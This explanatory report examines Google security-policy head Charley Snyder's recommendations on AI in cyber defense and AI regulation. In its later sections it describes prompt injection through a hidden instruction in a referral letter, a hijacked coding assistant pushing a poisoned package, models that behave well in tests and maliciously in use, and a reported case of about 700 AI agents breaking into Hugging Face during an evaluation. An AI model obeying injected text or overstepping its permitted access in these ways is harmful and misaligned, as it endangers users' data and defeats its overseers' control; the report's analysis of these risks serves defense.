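# Charley Snyder's recommendations to governments on AI security policy and regulation

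## Who Charley Snyder is and what he has said in public

Charley Snyder is the head of security policy at Google and a former cybersecurity official at the US Department of Defense. He works on government policy for computer security. Since 2023 his public statements have also covered artificial intelligence (AI), which can help both those who attack computer systems and those who defend them. He mainly advises governments to help defenders adopt AI, avoid rules that bind defenders while attackers ignore them, and write laws on reporting software flaws so that they do not put users at risk.

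Snyder's public record consists almost entirely of two blog posts, one essay and a handful of appearances. Much of the detail behind his recommendations comes from Google papers that he did not sign.

### One flaw in a hospital's software

Nearly everything Snyder recommends depends on a few ideas about software flaws. Suppose a hospital keeps its patient records in a program bought from a software company, and staff find a patient's file by typing a name into a search box. Because of a programming mistake, the program pastes whatever the user types straight into the command it sends to its database. Someone who types part of a database command instead of a name can retrieve every patient's file, or delete them all.

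The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break in or cause harm. It may go unnoticed in the program for ten years. An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability. Here it could be a single line of text, or a script that sends that line to every hospital running the same program. If attackers use the flaw before a fix is available, it is called a zero-day, because the software company has had no days to repair it.

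A patch is a software change that fixes the vulnerability, here by making the program treat typed text as a name and never as a command. It protects nobody until someone installs it, and a hospital has to test the new version first because a crash in its records system would also endanger patients. Snyder described the general problem to the European Parliament in 2022, according to *Microsoft, Google und Facebook kritisieren Staatstrojaner* (2022), an unofficial machine-made transcript that Tim Wurster edited for the German news site netzpolitik.org. Snyder said that Google can apply patches automatically on some platforms, but on others it has to wait for users to act.

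The wait matters more than headlines about zero-days suggest. *Escaping the Doom Loop*, an April 2023 Google white paper, argues that industry and policymakers have focused too much on zero-days and too little on what happens after a fix comes out. Patches can also be incomplete. In *New initiatives to reduce the risk of vulnerabilities and protect researchers*, Snyder (2023) reported that more than a third of the exploited zero-days Google analyzed in 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. In the hospital example, this would happen if a company fixed the patient search box but left the same mistake in the appointments box.

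A better answer is to build the program with database tools that always keep typed text separate from commands, so that no programmer can make this mistake in it. This is an example of secure by design, which means building products so that whole classes of flaws cannot arise, instead of fixing flaws one by one.

A researcher might find the search-box problem before an attacker does and report it to the software company, and later to the public, under agreed rules and deadlines. This process is called vulnerability disclosure. Researchers who look for flaws to get them fixed, not to exploit them, are doing good-faith security research, though a company that dislikes the news may still threaten to sue. Until the patch is ready, each additional person who learns of the flaw could leak it or use it. Much of the argument over laws that make companies tell governments about flaws is about this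 risk.

The hospital also runs hundreds of other programs, along with scanners, infusion pumps and door locks. It has to keep all of them patched, every day, because an attacker needs only one that isn't. Security specialists call this imbalance the defender's dilemma.

The phrase is somewhat too gloomy as a description of real attacks. An intruder who gets in through the search box still has to reach other machines, and the hospital has a chance to catch the intrusion at each step. Snyder expressed both views at the Parliament hearing. He called one exploit, which compromised iPhones through a message without the victim having to open a link, a weapon without a defense. When the committee's chair found this discouraging, Snyder answered that it was true only at the moment of attack, and that layered defenses and cooperation among companies and researchers had since led to patches. The phrase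 is probably close to the truth, though, for a hospital with two people in its computer department and a long list of old equipment.

### From the Pentagon to Google

According to his contributor biography on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, Snyder began his career in the US Congress as a professional staff member working on cybersecurity and counterterrorism. He then spent several years in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian staff that supports the head of the Pentagon. In his last post there, as deputy director of strategic cyber defense and capabilities, he developed policy for countering foreign cyber threats and protecting US networks.

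Two projects from those years bear most directly on what he recommends now. One was the pilot of Hack the Pentagon, a bug bounty, in which an organization pays outsiders who find and report flaws in its systems. The other was the Defense Department's vulnerability disclosure program, which gives outsiders a channel and a set of rules for reporting flaws. Lawfare calls him "responsible for" both. The digital rights group EFF (2023), in a later speaker biography, says more modestly that he "helped create and manage" the US government's first bug bounty, which is the safer wording because many people worked on that program. Either way, he helped persuade the Defense Department to invite outsiders to attack its websites before any other part of the US government had done so.

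After leaving the Pentagon, he was an affiliate of the Cyber Security Project at Harvard's Belfer Center, a research center for science and international affairs. He also led vulnerability management for a large financial institution, including its bug bounty programs and its dealings with outside researchers. By June 2022 he was at Google.

Snyder has handled software flaws as a government official, as a corporate customer that must install other companies' patches, and as an employee of a company that makes software for billions of people. This unusually broad experience gives weight to his views on disclosure. His views on AI rest on less experience of this kind. Neither biography mentions technical work on AI, and when he writes about what AI can do for defenders, he mostly reports what Google's engineers have built and what Google expects.

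### Whose interests the post serves

A head of security policy at a technology company follows proposed laws, learns from the company's engineers how those laws would affect its products, and puts the company's case to legislators and officials. EFF's biography of Snyder describes his Google post as organizing the company's expertise and technology to help solve public policy problems of safety and security.

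Google describes the same kind of work more plainly in an advertisement for a security policy manager. It places its security policy specialists in its Government Affairs and Public Policy department, as experts on issues "impacting our business", and asks them to advance "the goals of the company, our users, and society", with the company listed first. The advertisement does not name Snyder, but his title suggests that he works in or close to this group.

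Google has a stake in each of the three recommendations. It sells cloud computing and security services, so it gains if governments and hospitals buy AI defenses. Snyder writes in his essay on AI that cloud customers will benefit most. Google also trains large AI models, so it would have to obey the AI rules he warns against. It makes Android and Chrome, so disclosure laws determine whom it must tell about flaws in its products, and when.

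A recommendation that serves Google can still be right. On spyware, the interests of a company that wants secure phones mostly match those of a journalist who carries one. Google's interests may conflict with other people's on training data, where a rule that costs it money might protect them. In 2022 Sophie in 't Veld, the member of the European Parliament who was rapporteur for the spyware inquiry, raised a different conflict with the companies: a firm that exposes European governments for spying on their own citizens makes trouble for itself with the governments that legislate for it and supervise it. A policy head faces that pressure too, and it could make public statements milder than private opinions.

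### The public record, 2022 to 2024

Seven statements and appearances make up the dated record:

- On 14 June 2022, Snyder testified by video link to the European Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware, describing the trade in commercial hacking tools and asking for tighter restrictions on it.
- On 19 October 2022, he spoke about spyware and attacks on civil society at an event before the US midterm elections, as Axios' *A conversation on cybersecurity ahead of the midterm elections* (2022) records.
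- On 13 April 2023, he published the post on vulnerabilities, which announced Google's support for a legal defense fund for researchers and for a new advocacy group, the Hacking Policy Council.
- On 11 August 2023, he was due to speak on a panel about legal help for hackers at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, according to the program that EFF published.
- On 4 October 2023, at an election-security summit in Google's Virginia offices, he said that attackers were experimenting with AI to produce propaganda, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.
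- On 28 February 2024, he set out his case for AI in cyber defense in an essay that forms the main part of Venables and Snyder (2024), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a Google Cloud newsletter.
- On 22 July 2024, Snyder and Chun (2024), in *The next step in our fight against spyware*, explained why Google had joined a court filing in favor of spyware victims who want to sue in the United States.

Snyder testified at the first of two hearings at which the same committee heard Google. Agence Europe's *MEPs question ‘big tech’ position on cyber threat management* also dates that hearing, with Microsoft, Meta and Google, to 14 June. *Staatstrojaner gefährden die IT-Sicherheit von allen* (2022), another unofficial transcript, shows that Google's witness at the later hearing, on 26 October 2022, was Shane Huntley. The June transcript is a good guide to what Snyder argued, but its many small errors,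 including "Schneider" for "Snyder" at one point, make it unreliable for his exact words.

Snyder made most of these statements in venues that Google ran or sponsored. Three appeared on the company's own blogs. Google also sponsored the Axios event, hosted the election summit and gave the first money for the legal defense fund that the DEF CON panel discussed. Elected politicians questioned him on only one of the seven occasions, the June 2022 hearing, and their questions were about spyware. He has not faced comparable public questioning about AI regulation.

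The latest signed statement by Snyder that searches found dates from July 2024. They found no post, testimony, conference panel or AI summit appearance by him from 2025 or 2026, though he may have spoken at closed meetings or on panels that nobody wrote up. He had not left the field, since a September 2025 copy of the Hacking Policy Council's *What We Do* lists him on the council's advisory committee. But membership is weak evidence of his views on any one law, and several companies develop the council's positions together.

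AI changed the field most during this gap of more than two years. In October 2023 Snyder described attackers who were trying out AI for propaganda and for better-written messages to trick their victims. In June 2026 his colleague Kate Charlet told a panel in Washington that Google had recently seen an attacker use AI to find and exploit a zero-day for the first time, according to the transcript in Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026). On the same panel Ari Schwartz, director of an industry group called the Cybersecurity Coalition, said that Anthropic's Mythos model produces working exploit code with each flaw it finds. In the hospital example, attackers would have a usable attack as soon as the search-box flaw was found, instead of weeks later. Snyder has said nothing in public about any of this, so although his recommendations can be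 tested against the evidence of 2025 and 2026, we don't know whether he would still put them in the same way.

### Snyder, his colleagues and the company

Since 2024, other people have made Google's public case on AI and security. Charlet's work is the closest to Snyder's. She leads the company's public policy teams for privacy, safety and security. Like Snyder, she came from the Pentagon, where she was acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, according to *Kate Charlet*, a biography from the online safety organization FOSI. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, speaks for the company at a more senior level, as in *Resilience in the AI era* (Walker, 2026), a report on that year's Munich Security Conference.

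Google's security staff have also testified to Congress. Hansen (2025), in *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, addressed two House subcommittees in December 2025 as vice president in charge of privacy, safety and security engineering. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, did so in June 2026 as head of Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks hackers. Phil Venables was chief information security officer of Google Cloud when he introduced Snyder's essay in February 2024. Chris Betz had succeeded him by July 2026, when Poireault (2026) interviewed Betz in *Google Cloud’s New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses*.

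If Hansen or Walker repeats an argument that Snyder made in 2024, that is evidence that Google has kept the position, but not that Snyder has. If a colleague goes further than Snyder did, the additional claim is the colleague's alone. The February 2024 newsletter has a joint byline, but Venables wrote only the short introduction, and the essay is Snyder's alone. Snyder and Harold Chun, Google's director of security legal, are equal co-authors of the spyware post.

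Google has also published policy documents with no named author. Snyder's April 2023 post introduced *Escaping the Doom Loop*, and his 2024 essay introduced a longer white paper on AI, *Secure, Empower, Advance*. A third document, *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma*, is a page of policy priorities that takes up the white paper's theme. It is reasonable to think that Snyder agrees with the general line of the two papers he introduced. He may have written parts of them, but nobody outside Google can say which parts, so their details can only be treated as Google's claims.

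Snyder's views are hard to separate from his employer's even in the pieces he signs, because he nearly always writes "we". He never disagrees with the company in his published texts or quoted remarks. The February 2024 essay is the closest he comes to a personal voice. He writes there that most of his conversations about AI with policymakers and technologists over the previous year had been about its risks, and he wanted them to talk about its uses in defense as well.

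## Why he wants governments to use AI for cyber defense

Snyder wants governments to use AI in cyber defense because he thinks it can help defenders more than attackers. In a February 2024 essay, Venables and Snyder give three reasons: defenders have more data about attacks, AI can help programmers write secure software, and AI can take over routine security work. Snyder says that research and policy have to secure these advantages, and he doesn't treat the outcome as certain. The essay introduced Google's unsigned white paper *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), which contains most of the detailed reasoning and is worded more confidently.

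### More data about attacks

Security companies, cloud providers and governments hold huge records of malicious files, attempted break-ins and ordinary computer activity. Snyder says defenders have often had more of this data than they could use. A model trained on it can learn what an attack looks like and recognize the next one sooner, before the intruder moves from the first machine to more important ones. A hospital would then benefit from what the model learned from attacks on other hospitals, even if its staff never heard about them. Google says that one security company can learn from hundreds or thousands of customers' networks, and that no attacker can match the combined data of the security community.

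Google Cloud reports that its threat analysts and Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches code for flaws, together found a vulnerability in the database software SQLite that only attackers knew about. The attackers were about to use it, but Google reported it for patching first.

Snyder calls the data advantage "fragile" but doesn't explain why. The white paper says that some attackers will have better models than a particular defender, and that attackers can steal or tamper with defenders' models. The data also has to reach whoever protects the weaker organizations, so Google wants governments to publish useful datasets of their own and encourage companies to pool theirs.

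Pooled data can help attackers too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers trying out an add-on for an AI coding tool that drew on more than 85,000 real vulnerability cases, collected by a Chinese bug bounty platform between 2010 and 2016. Attackers can also use general-purpose models trained by others, and the report describes a trade in anonymous accounts for the best ones. Defenders' data advantage is probably real for spotting an attack in progress, but much smaller for finding new flaws, where a model's general skill with code matters more.

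### Software with fewer flaws

In the hospital example, an AI coding tool could detect the search-box mistake and suggest safer database tools while the programmer is still writing the code. Snyder also expects AI to help verify "formal properties" of a system, which means proving mathematically that it cannot do certain things. A proof might show that nothing a user types can run as a command. The flaw would never reach the hospital, so attackers couldn't find it there and the hospital wouldn't need to patch it. Of Snyder's three reasons, this one is most directly connected to fewer successful attacks.

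Snyder wrote about this as something for the future, and the evidence in early 2024 was modest. Google reported in its white paper that its Gemini model had fixed 15 percent of the bugs found by one family of testing tools, producing hundreds of patches. By September 2026, the company was using AI agents to scan every code change it deployed on its infrastructure, according to *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026). That is fast progress, but it is Google's account of its own practice, and few organizations have engineers like Google's.

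The benefit depends on safer code replacing old code faster than AI adds new flaws. The white paper concedes that, by helping developers produce more software, AI will make the digital world more complex unless someone intervenes. Old programs are the harder problem. The hospital's ten-year-old records system won't get safer until the software company repairs or replaces it. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, told the Associated Press that AI coding tools should eventually make hospitals and schools safer from routine attacks. But O'Brien (2026) reports in *‘It’s here’* that Ball also expects a transitional period in which the world might be more dangerous, and hardening existing software could take years.

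### Help for organizations without security staff

Security analysts spend much of their time on false alarms. They can use a model to sort alerts, explain in plain language what a suspicious program does and suggest a response, which leaves them more time for real intrusions. Snyder thinks AI can also improve security at organizations that have no security staff. Google argues that expert help from AI therefore benefits defenders more than attackers, because every attacker already has some skill, while many small organizations have none.

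Google's white paper says that generative AI saved the company's incident analysts 51 percent of their time. Google Cloud says its product is cutting Connecticut's cyber investigations from months to hours. Both figures come from the seller and concern organizations that already investigated incidents, so they are weak evidence of how much AI would help a clinic where nobody would know what to do with the model's advice.

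The argument also leaves out people who are not yet capable attackers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on weakly defended organizations, points out that most stages of an attack used to need skilled people, who were scarce. It cites earlier research in which turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. If AI can do that work, attackers can go after many more targets. A small clinic may have escaped attack until now mainly because no skilled criminal had time for it. Criminals can start using a new model the day they get access, while the clinic needs a budget, a contract and someone to set the system up. For such organizations, the opposite of Snyder's third reason could be true for some years.

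### From propaganda to a zero-day

Snyder's October 2023 remark that attackers were "absolutely experimenting" with AI was about propaganda and fake content. The Washington Times quotes nothing from him about AI that finds vulnerabilities. Four months later, Google's white paper still described the use of AI in break-ins as limited and mostly aimed at deceiving people.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 report describes the AI-assisted zero-day that Charlet later mentioned in Washington. Criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular web-based tool for managing computer systems. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

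The script itself showed signs of AI's role: tutorial-style explanations, a textbook layout and an invented severity score, all typical of code that a language model writes. Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. The signs in the script are better evidence that AI wrote it than that AI found the flaw, but the flaw was of a kind that language models are suited to finding. A developer had built a mistaken exception into the login rules. Conventional scanners tend to miss such errors because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. Language models are better at noticing that code contradicts its purpose.

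Snyder's 2023 remark was accurate when he made it. The attack is harder to reconcile with the white paper, which predicted that AI-powered discovery of vulnerabilities and exploits would benefit defenders more than attackers. A single attack that Google's defenders foiled doesn't refute that prediction, but it does show that ordinary criminals, not only governments, could benefit from the same capability within about two years.

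Attackers went further in using AI during 2026. By September, Google researchers were telling customers to assume that all attackers used AI in some way (Woollacott, 2026, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). In November, Google said that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The tools were fast but left many traces that defenders can use.

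The next day, Mancini (2026) reported in The Hill article *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* that attackers now use AI to scan software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes and build an attack on it without human involvement. This detail matters more for Snyder's case because better software tools don't help much in the days between a patch's release and its installation. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said the attacks used no groundbreaking methods but exploited unfixed problems faster and at greater scale.

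### What researchers say about the balance

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, conducted the most systematic study of whether AI favors attack or defense. He published the full analysis in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) and a shorter version for policymakers in *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025). Both report the same work, so they count as one piece of evidence.

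Lohn searched the literature for arguments about who has the advantage in cyberspace and found nine for attackers and nine for defenders. He added 48 propositions from other scholars about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how AI at several levels of ability would strengthen, weaken or alter each one. For example, one argument for attackers is that defense requires reliability, because a faulty patch can do as much damage as the attack it was supposed to prevent, while an attacker can often just try again. Highly capable but error-prone AI would therefore suit attackers better, while reliable AI would do more for defenders.

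The exercise produced 44 expected effects and no overall winner. One difficulty is deciding what to measure. If AI made all cyber activity cheaper, defenders would save more because they spend more, but attackers could use their savings to launch more attacks. Lohn predicts that AI will probably harden computer systems as long as defenders can keep up with the discovery of new flaws. He also describes defensive advantages that Snyder doesn't mention. Defenders can run large models on their own servers, while an attacker's agent inside the victim's network has to stay small or risk detection by sending data out. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by requiring human approval before anyone deletes important files.

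Lohn reasons carefully about the future but does not measure attacks, and calls the individual judgments preliminary. The analysis supports Snyder's claim that AI can favor defenders. It gives less support to Google's claim that attackers' gains will be much smaller, and the automated attacks on new patches in 2026 cast doubt on whether the condition Lohn set will hold.

Lohn grew more pessimistic during 2025. In May he thought that layered defenses, which give an intruder one obstacle after another, looked promising even against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December he was warning that AI-assisted hacking threatened that strategy, according to a summary of his opinion piece in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds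 that AI has traditionally helped defenders but that the newest models may disproportionately empower attackers. One reason it gives is that the most capable models are increasingly expensive to run, and an attacker can concentrate that spending on one target while a defender has to watch everything.

### What governments would do

Snyder's recommendation to adopt AI defenses holds even if his forecast is wrong and attackers gain more from AI than defenders do. In that case, a hospital or water company without AI defenses would be even more vulnerable.

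He singles out the public sector and critical infrastructure, the systems a society depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and banking. A government would buy AI security tools for its own networks and help the operators of essential services do the same. Google's white paper says that slow purchasing procedures are a large part of the problem, and recommends that governments update their procedures for buying cloud services so that agencies can buy new AI tools quickly. It also suggests that AI defenses may one day be compulsory for critical systems.

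Support also comes from outside the company. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, urges organizations that use business software to strengthen their defenses within months. It also recommends that the US government work with companies to find and patch the most urgent vulnerabilities. This second recommendation is important because a hospital that can fix ten flaws a week gets little help from a tool that lists a thousand.

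Snyder complains that publications about AI and security tend to demonstrate attacks, and he wants more work on building defenses. He has a point, although defenders often learn what to build from published attacks, and Google's white paper calls such research vital. A government can shift research toward defense by paying for working repairs. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, did this with its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for AI tools that find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. Google's *A summer of security* describes the company's role as a partner in the competition.

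Lohn is more specific about what else to fund. He recommends rewarding AI developers for doing simple defensive jobs without errors, and funding provably secure software, which so far exists only in small pieces. He also wants systems that can install patches without shutting down. These might help a hospital that can't switch off its records system more than another tool for finding flaws would.

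Snyder mentions guardrails on autonomous defenses in only half a sentence. The white paper says people must be able to audit what an AI defender has done and to redirect or stop it, but the amount of human approval should depend on the risk. For example, an agent might quarantine a suspicious email by itself but need a person's permission to disconnect a server that holds patient records.

Lohn notes that a defensive agent may shut down programs, disconnect systems or wipe machines, and that attackers could trick it into doing so. *AI Risk and Resilience* (2026), from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, has since warned that a single poisoned data source can similarly turn a trusted agent into a route for intruders. Yet waiting for human approval takes time, and Hultquist responded to the automated attacks of 2026 by saying that defenders must embrace AI agents or fall behind. Google's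 risk-based approach is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which actions are risky, and neither Snyder nor the white paper specifies them.

### Do cloud customers benefit most?

Snyder writes that organizations using cloud services will "particularly benefit" from all three advantages. Effective models need enormous amounts of data and computing power, which cloud companies have. He thinks it very unlikely that organizations could get similar gains on their own machines. The white paper adds that cloud providers already handle jobs such as patching the underlying infrastructure, so a customer with no security staff has less to do.

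For a small hospital this is probably right, mainly because of the patching. The argument about training is weaker, because a hospital can use a model without training it. A supplier can train the model in the cloud and build it into products that run elsewhere, and in its white paper, Google itself wants AI in devices and browsers as well as cloud platforms. Moving to the cloud also concentrates risk. Lohn observes that when many organizations depend on a few AI providers, defenders can focus on protecting those providers, but one failure can hurt everybody. He also sees a possible benefit in building AI into systems, since some may then no longer need an internet connection.

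Google's commercial interest in this claim has become more visible since Snyder wrote. In May 2026 the company launched a security product for organizations facing AI-driven attacks (deSouza, 2026, *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary*). Google's November post *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents that product alongside the company's warning about autonomous attacks. The warning may well be accurate, but a government should still get its estimates of the threat, and of how much cloud computing would reduce it, from someone who doesn't sell cloud services.

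### The AI Cyber Defense Initiative and Google's later requests

Google launched the AI Cyber Defense Initiative on 16 February 2024, around the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. Venables and Hansen (2024), in *How AI can strengthen digital security*, announced these commitments along with the white paper:

- $2 million in research grants and partnerships, with researchers at the University of Chicago, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford among the recipients
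- the open-source release of Magika, an AI tool that identifies file types and so helps to detect malicious software
- a program for 17 startups from Britain, the United States and the European Union that apply AI to security
- the expansion of a $15 million program of university cybersecurity seminars to all of Europe
- investment in European data centers, which would total more than $5 billion from 2019 to the end of 2024

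Snyder's essay presents the last item as a commitment to invest billions, but five of the six years it covers had already passed, and the data centers also serve Google's ordinary business. The research grants, which best match his call for scientific breakthroughs, were tiny by comparison. Magika may be the most useful item for a poor organization, because using it doesn't require buying anything from Google.

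Google's position has changed little since. Its policy page *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma*, which cites company reports from 2026, lists AI for cyber defense as a priority alongside secure AI development, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and software supply chain security. The page repeats the white paper's phrase about a "once-in-a-generation moment", and in it Google asks policymakers to work with companies and the public on developing and governing AI. It doesn't specify a budget, a law or a deadline. The 2024 white paper gives officials more to act on, and many of its most detailed requests concern rules that governments should not make.

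## Rules for AI that do not hold back defenders

In his part of the February 2024 newsletter he wrote with Venables, Snyder asks for a "balanced regulatory approach" to AI, to avoid a future in which attackers can innovate and defenders cannot. He doesn't define "balanced", and his one example of an unbalanced rule is a ban on training AI models on publicly available data.

### Who a ban on training data would bind

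Training data is the text, code and images from which a model learns. Google's white paper explains that developers train the most powerful models on large public datasets, then add private data and adjust the model for particular jobs. If a government banned training on large public datasets, the company that sells the hospital its security software would obey, because regulators could find and fine it and it could lose customers. Its next model would learn from much less public code and fewer published accounts of break-ins, so it would be worse at spotting the search-box flaw. Criminal gangs would ignore the ban, so only people who break the law would benefit from the data.

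This account is least convincing about criminals. Training a leading model from scratch costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*), so very few gangs will ever do it. They use other people's models, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download and adapt. If every large country enforced the ban, attackers' future models would get worse too, but the ones they had already downloaded would keep working.

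Snyder's argument is strongest when one country bans the practice and developers elsewhere continue it. This is realistic because the best open-weight models come from China. Hostile governments could also pay for their own training. Defenders in the country with the ban might use foreign models too, but Rescorla warns that a developer could build a model that behaves normally in tests and maliciously in use. A hospital would therefore have good reason not to let a foreign model read its patient records.

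An exemption for security work would solve the problem for specialized tools such as spam filters and malware detectors, which can be tiny. Google describes a text-processing model, RETVec, that has 230,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38 percent. A legislator could let companies train such tools on any public data with little harm to anyone else.

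General-purpose models are harder to exempt. Hansen told Congress that CodeMender, Google's agent for repairing vulnerabilities, runs on the company's Gemini models. People also use Gemini to write emails and advertisements. Exempting Gemini because it helps with security would exempt most of what Google does with AI. If the exemption covered only a separate security version, security customers alone would have to pay for the training. The best tools for finding and fixing flaws now depend on large general models, so an exemption would not answer Snyder's argument where defenders rely on those models.

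His example leaves out why anyone would propose such a ban. Writers, artists and publishers want a say in who copies their work, and people whose personal details are online may not want a model to learn them. Law-abiding companies do most of this copying, so they are the ones the ban is meant to bind. Hackers would ignore it, which would harm security but is no objection to it as copyright or privacy law. Legislators have to weigh that harm against the benefit to everyone else, and Snyder doesn't estimate how large the harm is.

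Google has since addressed copyright in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which compares training on public web pages to an art student taking inspiration from a gallery. Google wants such training to stay legal under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. But it thinks website owners should be able to keep their pages out of training with a machine-readable tag, as Walker (2024) had already proposed in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*. An opt-out has the same effect as a ban on a smaller scale, because law-abiding companies skip tagged pages and attackers don't. Google evidently accepts losing some data for the sake of the people who made it, a more moderate position than Snyder's example suggests.

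The opt-out may still be too weak. Gondwe (2026) points out in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that a large media company has lawyers and engineers to use it, while a freelance journalist may never learn that a model was trained on her work.

The white paper's other two examples are easier to defend. Some proposals would let people opt out of automated decisions, and Google wants an exception for security functions because one person's choice can expose others. If a nurse could opt out of the AI that detects suspicious logins, a thief with her password could reach patients' records. Google would extend the exception to tools that score how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent. This extension needs a limit, because a bank customer wrongly locked out by such a tool should be able to appeal to a person.

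The last example is a restriction on AI in critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, avoids this problem. It imposes strict duties on AI that serves as a safety component in systems such as water and electricity supply, but a sentence in its recitals excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. This exclusion gives Snyder most of what he wants, since a water company can install an AI intrusion detector without taking on those duties.

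### The model and everything around it

Snyder also thinks policymakers have paid too much attention to the model and too little to the technology around it. He writes that attackers take the easiest path, which will "seldom" require attacking the model itself.

Suppose the hospital adds an AI assistant that reads referral letters and updates patient files. The model runs on a server with an operating system, receives requests through an interface that other programs can use, and opens the records with a stored password. An attacker could steal that password instead of spending weeks studying the model. Google recommends familiar precautions, including checks on outside software and protection against dishonest employees and stolen accounts. It wants governments to include these precautions in their purchasing guidelines and critical infrastructure rules.

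Much of the recent evidence supports this. Mandiant reports that exploiting vulnerabilities was the most common way into victims' networks for the sixth year running. Google's own AI platform has had a weakness outside the model. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that researchers needed only one edit permission to create a rogue agent there, and that one compromised agent could take over all the others in the same project.

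Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, is the main evidence against Snyder's forecast. A referral letter might contain, in invisible type, an order to send the patient list to an outside address. Rescorla explains that a language model receives the user's instructions and the material to process as a single stream of text, and the markers between them don't reliably stop the model from confusing the two.

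This is the same mistake as in the search box, but it has no known complete fix. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model keeps instructions and data apart, and it may be impossible with current designs. Hansen suggested adapting defenses against database injection, such as cleaning up the input, and described several layers of protection around Google's models. Such layers can stop many attacks, but they can't rule out all attacks of this kind the way a well-built search box rules out database injection.

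Attackers already exploit people's trust in AI tools. In one intrusion Mandiant investigated, an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, which then recommended a software package the attacker had poisoned. The package stole login credentials and helped spread a worm, a program that copies itself, through about 100 of the company's code repositories. Mandiant also saw a criminal group use prompt injection to manipulate coding assistants and AI security scanners.

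Snyder's forecast now looks too confident, but his practical advice has held up well. Most of Mandiant's remedies are outside the model, such as checking each recommended package against an approved list and keeping passwords where the assistant can't read them. Rescorla describes the best current practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. The hospital could let its assistant read letters but not send email. That still wouldn't stop a malicious letter from making the assistant leave an allergy out of a summary, because the harm would come from the summary itself.

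Agents can also do damage when nobody attacks them. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Better barriers might have contained the agents, but explaining why they tried to break in requires looking at the models and how OpenAI trained them. Snyder's complaint that models get too much attention was more reasonable in February 2024, when most models only produced text, than it is now.

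### Google's risk-based rules

Snyder's essay doesn't describe what balanced rules would look like. It also doesn't use the phrase "risk-based", though Google often does. In an undated paper, *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, Google asks governments to regulate particular uses of AI through the agencies that already oversee each sector. A health regulator would judge AI in medical devices, and an energy regulator AI in power grids.

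Under this approach, the strictness of a rule depends on how severe and how likely a harm is. A catastrophic but very unlikely harm could still count as high-risk. The same technology can fall into different risk categories depending on its use. Facial recognition creates less risk when police use it to check their own officers' identities than when they use it to watch a crowd. Google also wants regulators to consider what is lost by not using AI, and to compare an AI system with the current way of doing the job rather than with perfection. An intrusion detector that misses one attack in ten could be a large improvement for a hospital that has no detector.

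Google says that a security patch should not trigger a new risk assessment of an AI product already on the market. Otherwise, a company might delay the patch until it finished the assessment, leaving users exposed for longer.

Google's position on risk assessment also fits poorly with Snyder's concern for organizations without security staff. Google argues that the organization using an AI system should assess its risks, because a supplier of general-purpose AI can't know what its customers will do with it. That is partly true, but a small clinic knows much less than Google about how a model fails, and it would be left with the harder part of the work. A sensible rule would require the supplier to test for known weaknesses such as prompt injection, and the clinic to decide what the system may access.

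### A regulator for the most powerful models

In 2024 Walker argued for strengthening existing agencies, since no country has a "Department of Engines". In a June 2026 paper, Google called for a new institution for the most advanced models, a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), but still favored regulating all other AI by sector. A contributor to Lawfare had proposed this structure in April, modeling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by brokers and polices them under the supervision of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

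Google describes a private organization with binding rules, paid for by the industry and subject to a federal agency's veto. Independent directors and industry representatives would make up the board. The organization could pay market salaries, which government agencies usually can't, and its staff could get clearance to see classified information about threats. Every company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a model would count as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That threshold would soon be replaced by a better test, based on whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

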